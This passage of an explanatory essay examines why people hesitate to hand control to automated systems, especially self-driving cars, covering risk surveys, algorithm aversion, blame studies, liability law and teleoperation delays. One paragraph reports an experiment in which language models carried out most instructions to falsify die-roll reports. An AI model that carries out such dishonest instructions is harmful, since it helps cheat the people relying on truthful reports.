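Under the rule, the car must be at least as safe as the person it replaces. People seem to want it to be much safer than that. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people to measure the difference. Insurance Journal (2018) describes them as a convenience sample of residents of Tianjin, China. Half judged the risks of human-driven vehicles and half those of self-driving ones. Each risk was given as a frequency, such as one death per a certain number of kilometres, and respondents said whether they would never accept it, find it hard to accept, find it easy to accept, or fully accept it.

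Liu and colleagues inferred the safety margin people require instead of asking them to name one. They fitted a curve for each group relating the share of people who accepted a risk to the logarithm of its frequency, then compared the risks that equal shares of each group accepted. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them equally. About half the respondents found the risk broadly acceptable when it was one hundredth of the current risk on the road.

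A strength of the design is that respondents saw only one kind of vehicle, so they couldn't simply declare that machines should do better. But few people have a firm opinion about one death per hundred million kilometres as opposed to one per billion, and the curve has to span such differences. In the interview *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the researchers said that a single survey was not conclusive.

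Waymo's record is already close to the lower of these margins. An 82% reduction in injury crashes makes them between five and six times less frequent. The comparison is loose, because the survey asked about deaths rather than injury crashes. Still, if four or five times safer were enough, and people knew and believed the figures, many more than the 7% Pew found should be comfortable in a driverless car.

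Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, doubt that a better safety record would solve the problem. In three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants, they traced the demand for extremely safe driverless cars to two biases. People believe that they drive better than average, and they show algorithm aversion, which means that after seeing an algorithm err, they prefer human judgement even when the algorithm errs less. Both biases proved hard to shift, and the researchers suggest that advocates of driverless cars may be wrong to emphasise safety so much.

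### Drivers who think they are above average

In the classic demonstration, *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?* (Svenson, 1981), students in the United States and Sweden compared their driving with that of the others in the room. Of the Americans, 93% put themselves in the more skilful half of the group and 88% in the safer half. The Swedish figures were 69% and 77%.

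Some of these students must have been wrong, since only half of a group can be in its better half. But most drivers can have fewer crashes than the average, because a few bad drivers can account for a large share of the crashes and raise the average.

This matters for the rule because *h* is the person's own error rate. A sober, rested, attentive driver is probably safer than the national average, which includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. She would be wrong to give up the wheel to a car only slightly better than that average. If she also overrates herself, she will demand a larger margin than she needs, but she will be applying the rule correctly to a wrong estimate of *h*.

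Waymo would like to compare its cars with an unimpaired, attentive driver, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. The closest available comparison is a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models, which have a better record than the average vehicle. The advantage hardly shrank against this tougher standard, although drivers of new cars aren't necessarily careful.

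Some critics also think the average driver is too low a standard. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts that the cars crash less than people do but still calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard. GHSA, which represents state highway safety offices, takes the opposite view in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, complaining that people expect flawless machines while quietly accepting human drivers' safety record.

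Regulators and drivers are partly answering different questions about how safe an autonomous car should be. A regulator who wants fewer deaths overall should welcome a car that is slightly safer than the average driver. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which deploying such cars early prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones. A careful driver deciding whether to ride in one can reasonably want it to be safer than that, because they may already be safer than average themselves.

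### Aversion to algorithms that err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with more than 2,000 participants. In some, people predicted how well business school applicants had later done, using information such as test scores and interview ratings. In others, they estimated how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

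Participants first made practice forecasts and learned the results, saw the model's practice forecasts and their results, did both, or did neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's. The human was usually the participant, but in one experiment it was another person.

People's errors were about 15% to 30% larger than the model's in the business school task and nearly twice as large in the airline task. Yet participants who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat the human. Participants lost much more confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes than in the human after seeing bigger ones.

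This is a real problem for a simple version of the performance explanation, because people were paying to avoid the better forecaster. It might also explain why so many taxi passengers prefer a human driver, since the aversion persisted when the alternative was somebody else's judgement. (Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people are happier to use an algorithm whose forecasts they can adjust, which raises the separate possibility that they value control itself.)

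Logg, Minson and Moore found what looks like the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise it. In one experiment, they guessed a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone got the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants moved about 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30% when they thought people had.

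The two results are compatible because people in the 2015 experiments were put off by seeing the model make mistakes, and Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail. The preference for algorithms also weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgement, and experienced forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. So people seem to start out fairly trusting of algorithms, then judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's, particularly if they think they are good at the task.

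Driving meets both conditions. Most drivers think they are good at it, and news of a driverless car's crash can reach millions of people who have never seen one complete a journey safely. Shariff and colleagues listed overreaction to accidents as an obstacle to driverless cars in *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (2017). People who ride in the cars mostly see uneventful journeys, which may be one reason they are more comfortable with the cars. Still, the experiments described above were about forecasts with small sums at stake, and nobody could be hurt.

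### When a safety margin is reasonable

It can also be sensible to require a machine to be safer than a person, not just as safe. Suppose someone is 95% sure that a driverless car is five times as safe as she is, but thinks there is a 5% chance that it has a hidden flaw that makes it twenty times as dangerous as she is. Her expected risk in the car is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 20, or 1.19 times her risk at the wheel. She should drive herself, even though she believes the car is almost certainly much safer. She needs evidence that rules out the hidden flaw, and a large safety margin in the published figures is one way to get it.

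Much of the data on Waymo comes from the company itself, and Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars keep to city roads mapped in advance. The IIHS study removes some of the doubt, because independent researchers reached nearly the same figure for injury crashes, but they also relied on the company for mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) attributes the industry's lack of a common measure to inconsistent reporting, and says this lack adds to public distrust. A passenger offered a ride by another company may have no crash rate to look at.

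Even a perfect driving record describes only past performance. Waymo pools the miles from all its software and hardware versions because separating them by version would leave too few for a comparison. A passenger rides with the current version, which has driven only some of those miles.

These are good reasons to want a margin, but they make the performance explanation harder to test. If someone turns down a car with an excellent record, a defender of the explanation can always say that she doubts the record. A refusal counts against the explanation only when the person accepts that the machine is capable. Wheeler and colleagues came close to creating that situation when they asked people to assume that an AI system was capable, and in most answers people still kept at least part of the task. Some of them may still have worried about errors, since a capable system can make mistakes, but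 it is hard to believe that all of them did.

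## The responsibility explanation

According to the responsibility explanation, people resist sharing control with a machine when they would be held responsible for actions they can't control. A person can believe that a machine drives well and still not want to be responsible for its crashes. People hand over a whole task more easily because someone else is then responsible for it, or because the errors are too small for anyone to be held responsible.

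According to this explanation, a person can fairly be held responsible for an outcome only if she had some control over it and knew what was going on. Sharing a fast task with a machine reduces both her control and her knowledge. If something goes wrong, other people blame her anyway because she was the human closest to the controls. She therefore has good reason to refuse to share control, even if the machine rarely makes mistakes.

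### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), applies the first step to machines. A person is responsible for an action only if she knows the particular facts surrounding it and is free to choose among alternatives in light of them. With ordinary machines, these conditions determine who is responsible. The operator learns from the manual how the machine will behave, which gives her control over it. Someone who burns down her house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

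Machines that learn disrupt this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and loses money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory, in ways nobody could have predicted. Matthias calls such cases the responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

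The responsibility gap may be narrower than Matthias suggests. A company that sells a machine that learns by trial and error knows the machine will make errors, even if it can't predict which ones, and could be held responsible for the decision to sell it. Matthias accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for failing to advertise the dangers, but he treats that as separate from the question of who is responsible for the executive's wait.

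A driver using supervised automation has a milder version of the same problem. She can't see what the system has detected, so she lacks some of the knowledge that responsibility requires. By the time it is obvious that the system has missed a pedestrian, she may have about a second to act.

Matthias also gives an example set on Mars that is awkward for the responsibility explanation. A NASA technician is driving a vehicle from Earth when it falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and the radio delay. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. He then supposes that the vehicle learns to judge terrain and drives into a hole without any command. The operator didn't send it there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound.

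An autonomous rover creates a very clear responsibility gap, yet it is the kind of machine that people seem happiest to let operate on its own. So a gap can't be enough to put people off. It may matter more who suffers if others insist on finding someone to blame. A space agency can write off a lost rover, but a motorist whose car kills someone may face prosecution.

### The nearest human

In practice, somebody is usually held responsible when an automated system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a person who takes the blame despite having had little control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. In this case, the person protects the reputation of the technology.

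One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve opened as it should have but then jammed open, so cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct display of the water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that would have helped. Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission described the control room's problems but concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects that the designers of the control room and the managers who had ignored a recurring fault in the filters escaped blame.

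She also discusses the Uber test car that killed a woman crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle in March 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver isn't a pure case of a crumple zone, because federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. Still, Uber had designed her job, which was to watch a car that rarely required intervention.

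Elish chose a few famous accidents, and they can't establish how often people misplace blame. Experiments are better suited to that.

### Blame when the driver and the car both err

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports five studies in which Americans read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. When a human and a machine shared control, the car had a primary driver and a secondary driver, who monitored the primary driver and was supposed to correct its errors. Either driver could be the human or the machine. In some stories, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver wrongly steered into the pedestrian. In others, the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to swerve, so both had erred. Participants used a 100-point scale to rate how much each driver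 was to blame and, in the first three studies, how much each had caused the death.

When only one driver erred, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine, rather than automatically blaming whoever was nearest. In the first study, a mistake raised a driver's blame rating by 64 points. A human who was steering correctly until the machine overrode her was rated only about 21.

They did treat humans and machines differently when both had erred.

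| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Written stories | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Written stories | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. Choice between killing one pedestrian and killing five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Stories in the style of news reports | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. The same news reports, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The participants in studies 1 to 4 came from Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Studies 4 and 5 used the same design, so the fall from 10.7 to 2.6 points is probably due to the difference in participants. The 2.6-point difference is statistically reliable but small on a 100-point scale. Someone who had seen only the first two studies would greatly overestimate how much more the American public blames the driver.

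The human's presence also reduced the machine's share of the blame. In the second study, a machine that drove alone and hit the pedestrian got a rating of 75.6. When a human was supposed to be supervising it, its rating fell to 59.5 for the same failure.

Someone deciding whether to use supervised automation should worry about how much blame she would get, and hardly at all about how that compares with the machine's. In the regression for the representative sample, a human supervisor who fails to correct the car is rated about 70 out of 100 for blame, and the machine about 66. The public blames both heavily, and the supervisor can't shift her blame to the manufacturer.

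Awad and colleagues told participants that the human had failed to intervene, but not whether she could have done so in time. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) examined this question in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. Each of their 250 participants read one of five versions of a story. In every version, a car that has driven itself successfully for a long time suddenly asks the driver to take over, she fails to do so, and the car crashes. The versions differed in whether she had been paying attention, had chosen to use the entertainment system for a short or a long time, or had been mind-wandering for a short or a long time.

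Participants rated a distracted driver's awareness of the situation about 31 points lower than an attentive driver's, and they connected lower awareness with less ability to avoid the crash. But their ratings of the driver's ability had no detectable effect on how responsible they held her, and no blame shifted to the car or the manufacturer when she was less able to act. They rated the car's responsibility about 65 points below the driver's and the manufacturer's about 56 points below.

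Blaming a driver for being unable to act is reasonable if she let her attention lapse by deciding to read the news. It is harder to justify if her mind wandered, which is a normal result of watching a machine that needs no help, yet participants blamed drivers about equally in both cases. Beckers and colleagues also cite several studies in which people shifted responsibility to the car or its maker when the occupant had no means of overriding it. A driver may therefore be blamed more if she has a steering wheel she can't use in time than if she has no steering wheel.

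Jurors hear far more detail than people in these experiments, and they can divide the blame. Awad and colleagues feared that juries would absolve manufacturers when a human had also erred, but a federal jury in Miami did not do so in August 2025. It considered a fatal crash in which a Tesla driver had looked away from the road to find his phone while the car's Autopilot system was on. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to him and 33% to Tesla, and awarded about $243 million against the company. One verdict can't show what juries usually do, but the public may well approve of this one. FOX 7 Austin's *Poll* reports that most respondents to a SAVE-US poll in Austin, Dallas and Houston thought manufacturers should bear some responsibility for crashes involving driver-assistance systems.

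These experiments support the claim that other people will blame a driver for failing to correct a machine. They don't test whether drivers expect this blame, or whether expecting it makes them reluctant to share control.

### Meaningful human control

Some philosophers have looked for ways to let a machine act by itself without losing the person who answers for it. The best-known proposal is the account of meaningful human control by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018). It has two conditions, which Tiebosch (2024), in *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, explains:

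- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour must respond to the reasons and intentions of the relevant people, even when none of them is intervening.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one human who understands how it behaves and understands their own moral responsibility for it.

Tiebosch illustrates the difference between tracking and tracing with the example of Mark, who tells a medical system to diagnose a patient and gets a wrong answer that leads to harmful treatment. The system meets the tracking condition because it did what Mark intended. But if Mark has no medical training and can't follow how the system reached its answer, it fails the tracing condition, and it would be unjust to hold him morally responsible.

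Neither condition requires anyone to steer. Under a later refinement, a system can even override a person's immediate wish when it conflicts with her longer-term aims, as a car might by blocking a swerve into traffic. A rover that plans its own path can therefore be under meaningful human control if it acts in line with its team's aims and the team includes engineers who know how it behaves. A car with supervised automation may not be, even with a driver's hands on the wheel, if she doesn't understand when it is likely to fail.

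The responsibility explanation needs this order, which would account for why people are relaxed about the rover and uneasy about the car. But meaningful human control is a philosopher's standard for designing systems, so it isn't evidence of what makes ordinary people uneasy.

### Moving liability by law

If people avoid automated cars because they fear being held responsible, a law that reduces their responsibility should make them more willing to use them. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for criminal liability. It defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in a position to control an authorised self-driving car but is not controlling it. While the self-driving feature is engaged, the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the authorities must take the matter up with the "authorised self-driving entity",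 the company responsible for the car's self-driving.

The user-in-charge's immunity does not cover duties unrelated to driving style, such as having insurance. If the car signals her to take over, she becomes responsible as a driver again once the time allowed runs out. To be authorised, the car must give her enough time to respond and must deal safely with the situation if she doesn't.

Under the Act, a car is travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A driver who has to supervise the automation therefore gets no immunity. This closely matches the responsibility argument, since the Act removes a person's liability once she is no longer expected to prevent errors.

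A legal system can deal with much of the financial side of Matthias's gap without settling who deserves blame. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove that any particular person had control.

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the immunity depends on detailed regulations and the authorisation of cars. In June 2025, the government said it would allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and aimed to have the full Act in force in the second half of 2027. The effect of the immunity on British motorists is therefore still unknown.

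### Level 3 cars in the showroom

Mercedes-Benz came closer to testing whether buyers want this protection. In 2022, it began selling Drive Pilot, a level 3 system, in Germany, and later offered it in California and Nevada. The company said it would accept responsibility if the system caused a crash, provided the driver had met her obligations.

Buyers don't seem to have cared much. In early 2026, Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class, and German press reports attributed the decision to weak demand and high costs. The trade press reported that BMW was dropping its own level 3 system from the 7 Series. Stellantis had already shelved a level 3 system in 2025, according to Reuters, partly because it doubted that customers wanted one. General Motors has announced a system for 2028 that will let drivers look away, but Mercedes-Benz has turned to supervised automation, which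 also works on city streets but leaves the driver responsible for what the car does.

These sales are a poor test of the demand for protection from liability, because Drive Pilot had other drawbacks. It was an expensive option on an expensive car. It worked only on suitable motorways in good conditions, and at first only in slow traffic at up to 60 km/h. Serious crashes are rare in a traffic jam, so Mercedes-Benz was offering to take over a liability that few drivers would incur. Like any level 3 system, Drive Pilot could also return control to the driver.

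Still, the result counts against a strong version of the responsibility explanation. If liability were the main thing keeping people from automated driving, a manufacturer's promise to bear it should have been a strong selling point. Supervised systems have sold in far larger numbers, although they leave the driver responsible for everything. Their users may not realise this, may not expect to crash, or may think the convenience is worth the risk.

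### Delegating to escape blame

Responsibility can also make people more willing to delegate. The rule for delegating in the performance explanation shows how, once it includes blame. As before, *h* and *m* are the person's and the machine's chances of error, *L* is the loss from an error, *w* the effort of the task and *c* the cost of checking. Let *B* be what it costs her to take full blame for an error, and let *s* be the share of that blame she gets when the error is the machine's. She should delegate when

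*m*(*L* + *sB*) + *c* < *h*(*L* + *B*) + *w*.

Suppose that all the blame for a machine's error falls on somebody else, so *s* = 0. If being blamed would be as bad for her as the error itself, she should accept a machine that errs twice as often as she does, even if it saves her no effort, because she avoids the blame for its errors.

If *s* = 1, she gets the same blame for the machine's errors as for her own. A supervising driver saves little effort, so *w* and *c* are about equal, and the rule reduces to *m* < *h*, the same condition as when nobody blames anyone. Being answerable for the machine alone doesn't give her a reason to avoid it, because she would be answerable for her own driving too. Responsibility would add to her reluctance only if she minded being blamed for something she couldn't prevent more than being blamed for her own mistake, which would make *s* greater than 1. That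 is plausible, since unfair blame is especially upsetting, but none of the blame experiments measured it.

Economists have found that people use human delegates as scapegoats. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher had one player choose between splitting money equally among four people and splitting it in favour of himself and one other player. He could also delegate the choice to that other player. The two who stood to lose could then pay to punish either of them. When the delegate chose the unequal split, most of the punishment fell on the delegate rather than on the player who had handed over the choice.

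*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos et al., 2022) describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber with a similar lesson. Participants hired agents to decide how much money to give away on their behalf, and tended to choose the agents who would give least. Donations fell, although participants did not have to ask the agents directly to give less.

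*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether machines provide the same cover. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, and claiming a six every time would earn 60. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to use one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

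| Who reported, and how | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine, which the participant told what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| A machine, which the participant trained by choosing an example dataset | about 50% |
| A machine, which the participant gave a goal between maximum accuracy and maximum profit | about 15% |

People asked for more cheating when they could leave the details to the machine. Turning a dial towards "maximize profit" doesn't feel much like lying. But honesty also fell when participants had to write down each false report, which the researchers hadn't expected, so vagueness can't fully explain the effect. Delegating the reporting seems to be enough to make dishonesty easier.

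These results concern what people ask a machine to do once they have delegated, whereas the responsibility explanation is about whether they delegate at all. The second study, with 801 participants, let those in the machine conditions choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues predicted that more would delegate when the instructions could be vague, because vagueness would make it easier to avoid responsibility. About half delegated whatever the method, so the option to be vague affected what people asked of the machine but did not lead more of them to use it.

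In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. Those who wanted to cheat had little reason to prefer a human. Köbis and colleagues found that human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while four language models, all now several generations old, carried out about 60% to 95%. Yet 74% of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they wanted to do the task themselves in future.

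Delegating to a machine can relieve people of a sense of wrongdoing, but there is little sign in these experiments that people delegate for that reason. The stakes were a few cents, and nobody could catch or punish a cheat. The motive may be stronger for a manager who uses an algorithm to choose whom to dismiss, because the manager has far more blame to escape.

### The version that survives

People don't always resist autonomous machines when responsibility is unclear. The rover is a counterexample, and experiments on delegation suggest that unclear responsibility can even tempt people to delegate.

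A narrower claim is easier to defend, that people have reason to resist an arrangement that reduces their control but leaves them with the blame. Supervised automation is such an arrangement under British law and in the judgment of participants in the blame experiments. A robotaxi ride removes both control and blame, so this reason doesn't apply to it. The evidence that the reason is a good one is clearer than the evidence that people act on it. Few buyers chose level 3 cars, which would have relieved them of some of the blame, and few opponents of driverless cars in Quotezone's survey worried most about insurance and liability.

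The narrower claim also doesn't explain why most people in YouGov's polls would choose a taxi with a human driver. Nobody blames a taxi passenger for a crash, so fear of being blamed can't be the reason. Some of them may instead want to be able to hold someone else responsible, but a manufacturer that accepted liability might satisfy that wish just as well as a driver.

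## The feedback explanation

A driver who supervises an automated car must notice and correct its errors before they do harm. Someone who orders detergent through a shopping agent must do the same, but has all evening to do it. According to the feedback explanation, this difference in time is why people are willing to delegate the purchase but reluctant to share control of the car.

The explanation compares the time a person needs to correct an error with the time she has before it causes harm that she can't undo. The time she needs includes the feedback delay and the time she takes to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it. If she has far more time than she needs, she can relax. If she has barely enough, she must concentrate throughout. If she has too little, she is nominally in control of the machine but can't correct the error before it causes that harm.

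Neither time depends on how often the machine errs or on who is blamed when it does. A car that makes one serious mistake in a million miles may still leave the driver only a second to deal with it, and she could reasonably dread having to react that quickly even if the law held the manufacturer fully responsible.

### Move and wait

The classic experiments on slow feedback date from the 1960s, when engineers wanted to know whether someone on Earth could operate a mechanical arm in space. Some researchers had assumed that the radio delay would make this impossible. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, had people pick up a small block with a remote arm that could move in two directions and close its jaws. The delay was 0, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds.

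Continuous steering works badly with such a delay. By the time an operator sees the jaws reach the block, she has already commanded another second or more of movement, so they go past it. Operators therefore made a short movement, waited to see its effect, and then moved again. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most adopted this move-and-wait strategy spontaneously, for both simple and complex tasks.

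They did it so consistently that he could predict how long a task would take with a delay from how people performed without one. Let *t* be the time the task takes without a delay, *N* the number of times the operator has to wait, *d* the delay, and *r* her reaction time, which is about 0.2 seconds. The completion time *T* is then

*T* = *t* + *N*(*d* + *r*).

Suppose that picking up a block takes 6 seconds without a delay and that the operator has to wait three times. With a delay of 3.2 seconds, the task takes 6 + 3 × (3.2 + 0.2), or 16.2 seconds, which is tedious but possible.

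If the block is on Mars, a radio signal might take 25 minutes to get there and back, depending on where the planets are. The task then takes 6 + 3 × (1,500 + 0.2) seconds, or about 75 minutes. The operator makes the same movements and needs no more skill than before, but she spends all except about seven seconds waiting.

*Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) tested whether the prediction also held for an arm that could move in all the ways a human arm and hand can. Black created a 3.5-second delay by threading one tape through two video recorders about 26 inches apart, so that the second played back what the first had just recorded. His three subjects stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg. The tasks took about ten times as long with the delay as without it. When he plotted average completion time against the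 average number of waits, the points lay almost on a straight line, as Ferrell's result implied.

The delay did the most harm where a task needed precision. The subjects had trouble judging depth on a television screen, and without a delay they got round this by wobbling the peg about the hole until it looked right, which they couldn't do with a delay of 3.5 seconds. The size of the hole made no clear difference to how long they took to position the peg without the delay, but it made a significant difference with it. Besides saving time, fast feedback therefore lets people find the right position by trial and error when they couldn't have worked it out beforehand.

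Much shorter delays also matter. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) reports that an extra 200 milliseconds of delay slows down a robot's operator because she overshoots, waits and has to reverse. People hardly notice delays below about 100 milliseconds, and reducing them further gains little. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) found in an experiment that people driving a mobile robot by remote control first became significantly slower and less accurate when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. They were slowing down deliberately to keep the robot on its path. People also cope with long delays by taking more time.

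### From operator to supervisor

The formula also shows that when the delay is long, engineers can save much time only by reducing the number of waits. They can't make radio signals travel faster, and saving a second or two of movement is pointless when each wait lasts 25 minutes. An arm that finds and grips the block by itself needs only one command, so the operator waits once to see whether it worked, which cuts her 75 minutes to 25.

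Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control in 1967 on this reasoning. *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1967) reported an early test. The operator had to put a block into a hole on a computer screen, using two knobs to steer a pair of fingers. She could also switch on automatic routines for the three fiddly parts of the job: picking up the block, searching for the hole, and lowering and releasing the block. The computer ignored her steering while a routine was running, but she could switch the routine off at any time.

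The routines seemed to help when the task was hard to do by direct control. They took more training to use, and they reduced the need for close watching more than they saved time. Operators also tended to want a picture while a routine was running, even though they had nothing to do, because it reassured them that the routine was doing what they had intended. McCandlish calls this evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that people want to see what a machine is doing even when they have chosen to leave it alone.

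He also found that operators performed about as well when they saw the picture only intermittently, and he suggested that several of them might share one video channel. This works for moving blocks because the blocks stay still between views, but it would be dangerous for driving on a motorway.

Later, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan divided the work differently, leaving the unpredictable parts of a task to the person and giving the well-defined parts to the machine. Sheridan also describes a display that draws a stick-figure arm over the delayed picture to show immediately where the real arm should end up. The operator can then make several movements before she stops to check, so she waits less often. The display gives her fast feedback again, although that feedback is a prediction.

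In all of these arrangements, the operator makes her corrections between steps, when the arm is still, and nothing gets worse while she thinks.

### Fifty metres on Mars and forty-five on the motorway

A rover on Mars and a car on a motorway travel surprisingly similar distances before a person's correction can take effect.

| Vehicle | Speed | Time before a correction arrives | Distance covered |
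|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 120 metres an hour | 25 minutes | 50 metres |
| Car | 30 metres a second | 1.5 seconds | 45 metres |

The rover does slightly worse on this measure. If distance caused the unease, people should be at least as uneasy about the rover as about the car.

Although the rover's operators need far more time than a driver to make a correction, they can usually take as long as they need. If the rover's software can't reliably assess the ground ahead, the rover can stop and send pictures to the engineers who planned the drive, and the rocks will be in the same place when they reply. A driver has less time because a car can't stop in the middle lane while traffic keeps coming from behind.

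People can cope with a delay in remote control if the task lets them pause. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, Korte, Nair and colleagues (2014) asked people to guide a robot arm along a set path. When the delay exceeded about 1.5 seconds, people began to move and pause, which took longer but kept the arm on the path. The researchers then made them keep to a set pace and finish within 90 seconds. Accuracy now tended to get much worse beyond 1.5 seconds, and some people couldn't finish in time. The study was small, and with the pace imposed, the effect was statistically significant only among those who had experience of remote control or similar games. Even so, it separates the effect of delay from the effect of time pressure, which the examples of the rover and the car do not.

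Targets and vehicles keep moving while a person waits for delayed feedback. In *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*, Adams (1961) had people follow a moving target with a delay. He also built a small cart at Stanford that a person steered by television, with a delay of about two and a half seconds to imitate driving on the Moon. According to a history of the project by Les Earnest, who later worked at Stanford, nobody could steer the cart reliably above about 0.3 kilometres an hour. At that speed, it moved about 20 centimetres before the driver could see the effect of a turn.

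### Why it is hard to supervise a fast machine

The driver of a car with supervised automation has almost no feedback delay, since she can see the road and feel the car directly. Her difficulty is noticing that the system has gone wrong and working out what to do, and automation makes her slower at both.

Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, but then rely on a human operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Even a highly motivated operator can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens, and manual skills fade without use. The automation is most likely to hand back control when conditions are abnormal, so an operator who is out of practice needs more skill than usual.

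Bainbridge adds that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, a car that steers against the pull of a soft tyre would give its driver little sign of trouble until it could no longer compensate. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person could, the person can't check each one as it happens and can judge only whether the overall result looks reasonable. In a car, the result may look reasonable until a second before a crash.

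Engineers say that someone is out of the loop when she has stopped following a process and can't step in well. Endsley and Kiris measured this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their participants made navigation decisions for a simulated car journey, with varying amounts of help from an expert system. When the system failed, people who had been using it took longer to decide for themselves than people who had been working without it. Full automation also left them with a poorer understanding of the situation, while intermediate levels reduced their understanding less. Endsley and Kiris attribute this to the switch from active to passive processing, since people take in less when they watch a decision than when they make it.

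Steering, unlike choosing a route, can't wait a few seconds. *Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. Drivers needed 2.7 seconds on average to take over from the automation, but the averages in different experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were faster when the situation was urgent and slower when they had been holding a device or looking at something other than the road.

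Even a small steering error leaves a driver little time to take over. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. If it is travelling at 30 metres a second and pointing one degree off the direction of the lane, it drifts sideways at about half a metre a second and crosses the line in 1.7 seconds. A driver who took over in the average time would be a second too late.

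An alert driver with her hands on the wheel can react faster than that, and a level 3 system is supposed to warn her earlier. But most takeover experiments measure the time from a warning or an obvious hazard, and a supervised system may give no warning if it has misread the road. Drivers also need longer to drive well again than to grab the wheel. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after the automation handed back control. In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (2013), Gold and colleagues found that drivers given a shorter warning reacted sooner but generally made worse manoeuvres.

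Making drivers watch the road may not solve the problem. Wen and colleagues describe a test-track experiment that Victor and colleagues reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, yet 21 of the 76 drivers hit an object in their path while looking at it. The car had driven almost perfectly until then, and many of these drivers apparently expected it to steer or brake, though they could have done so themselves.

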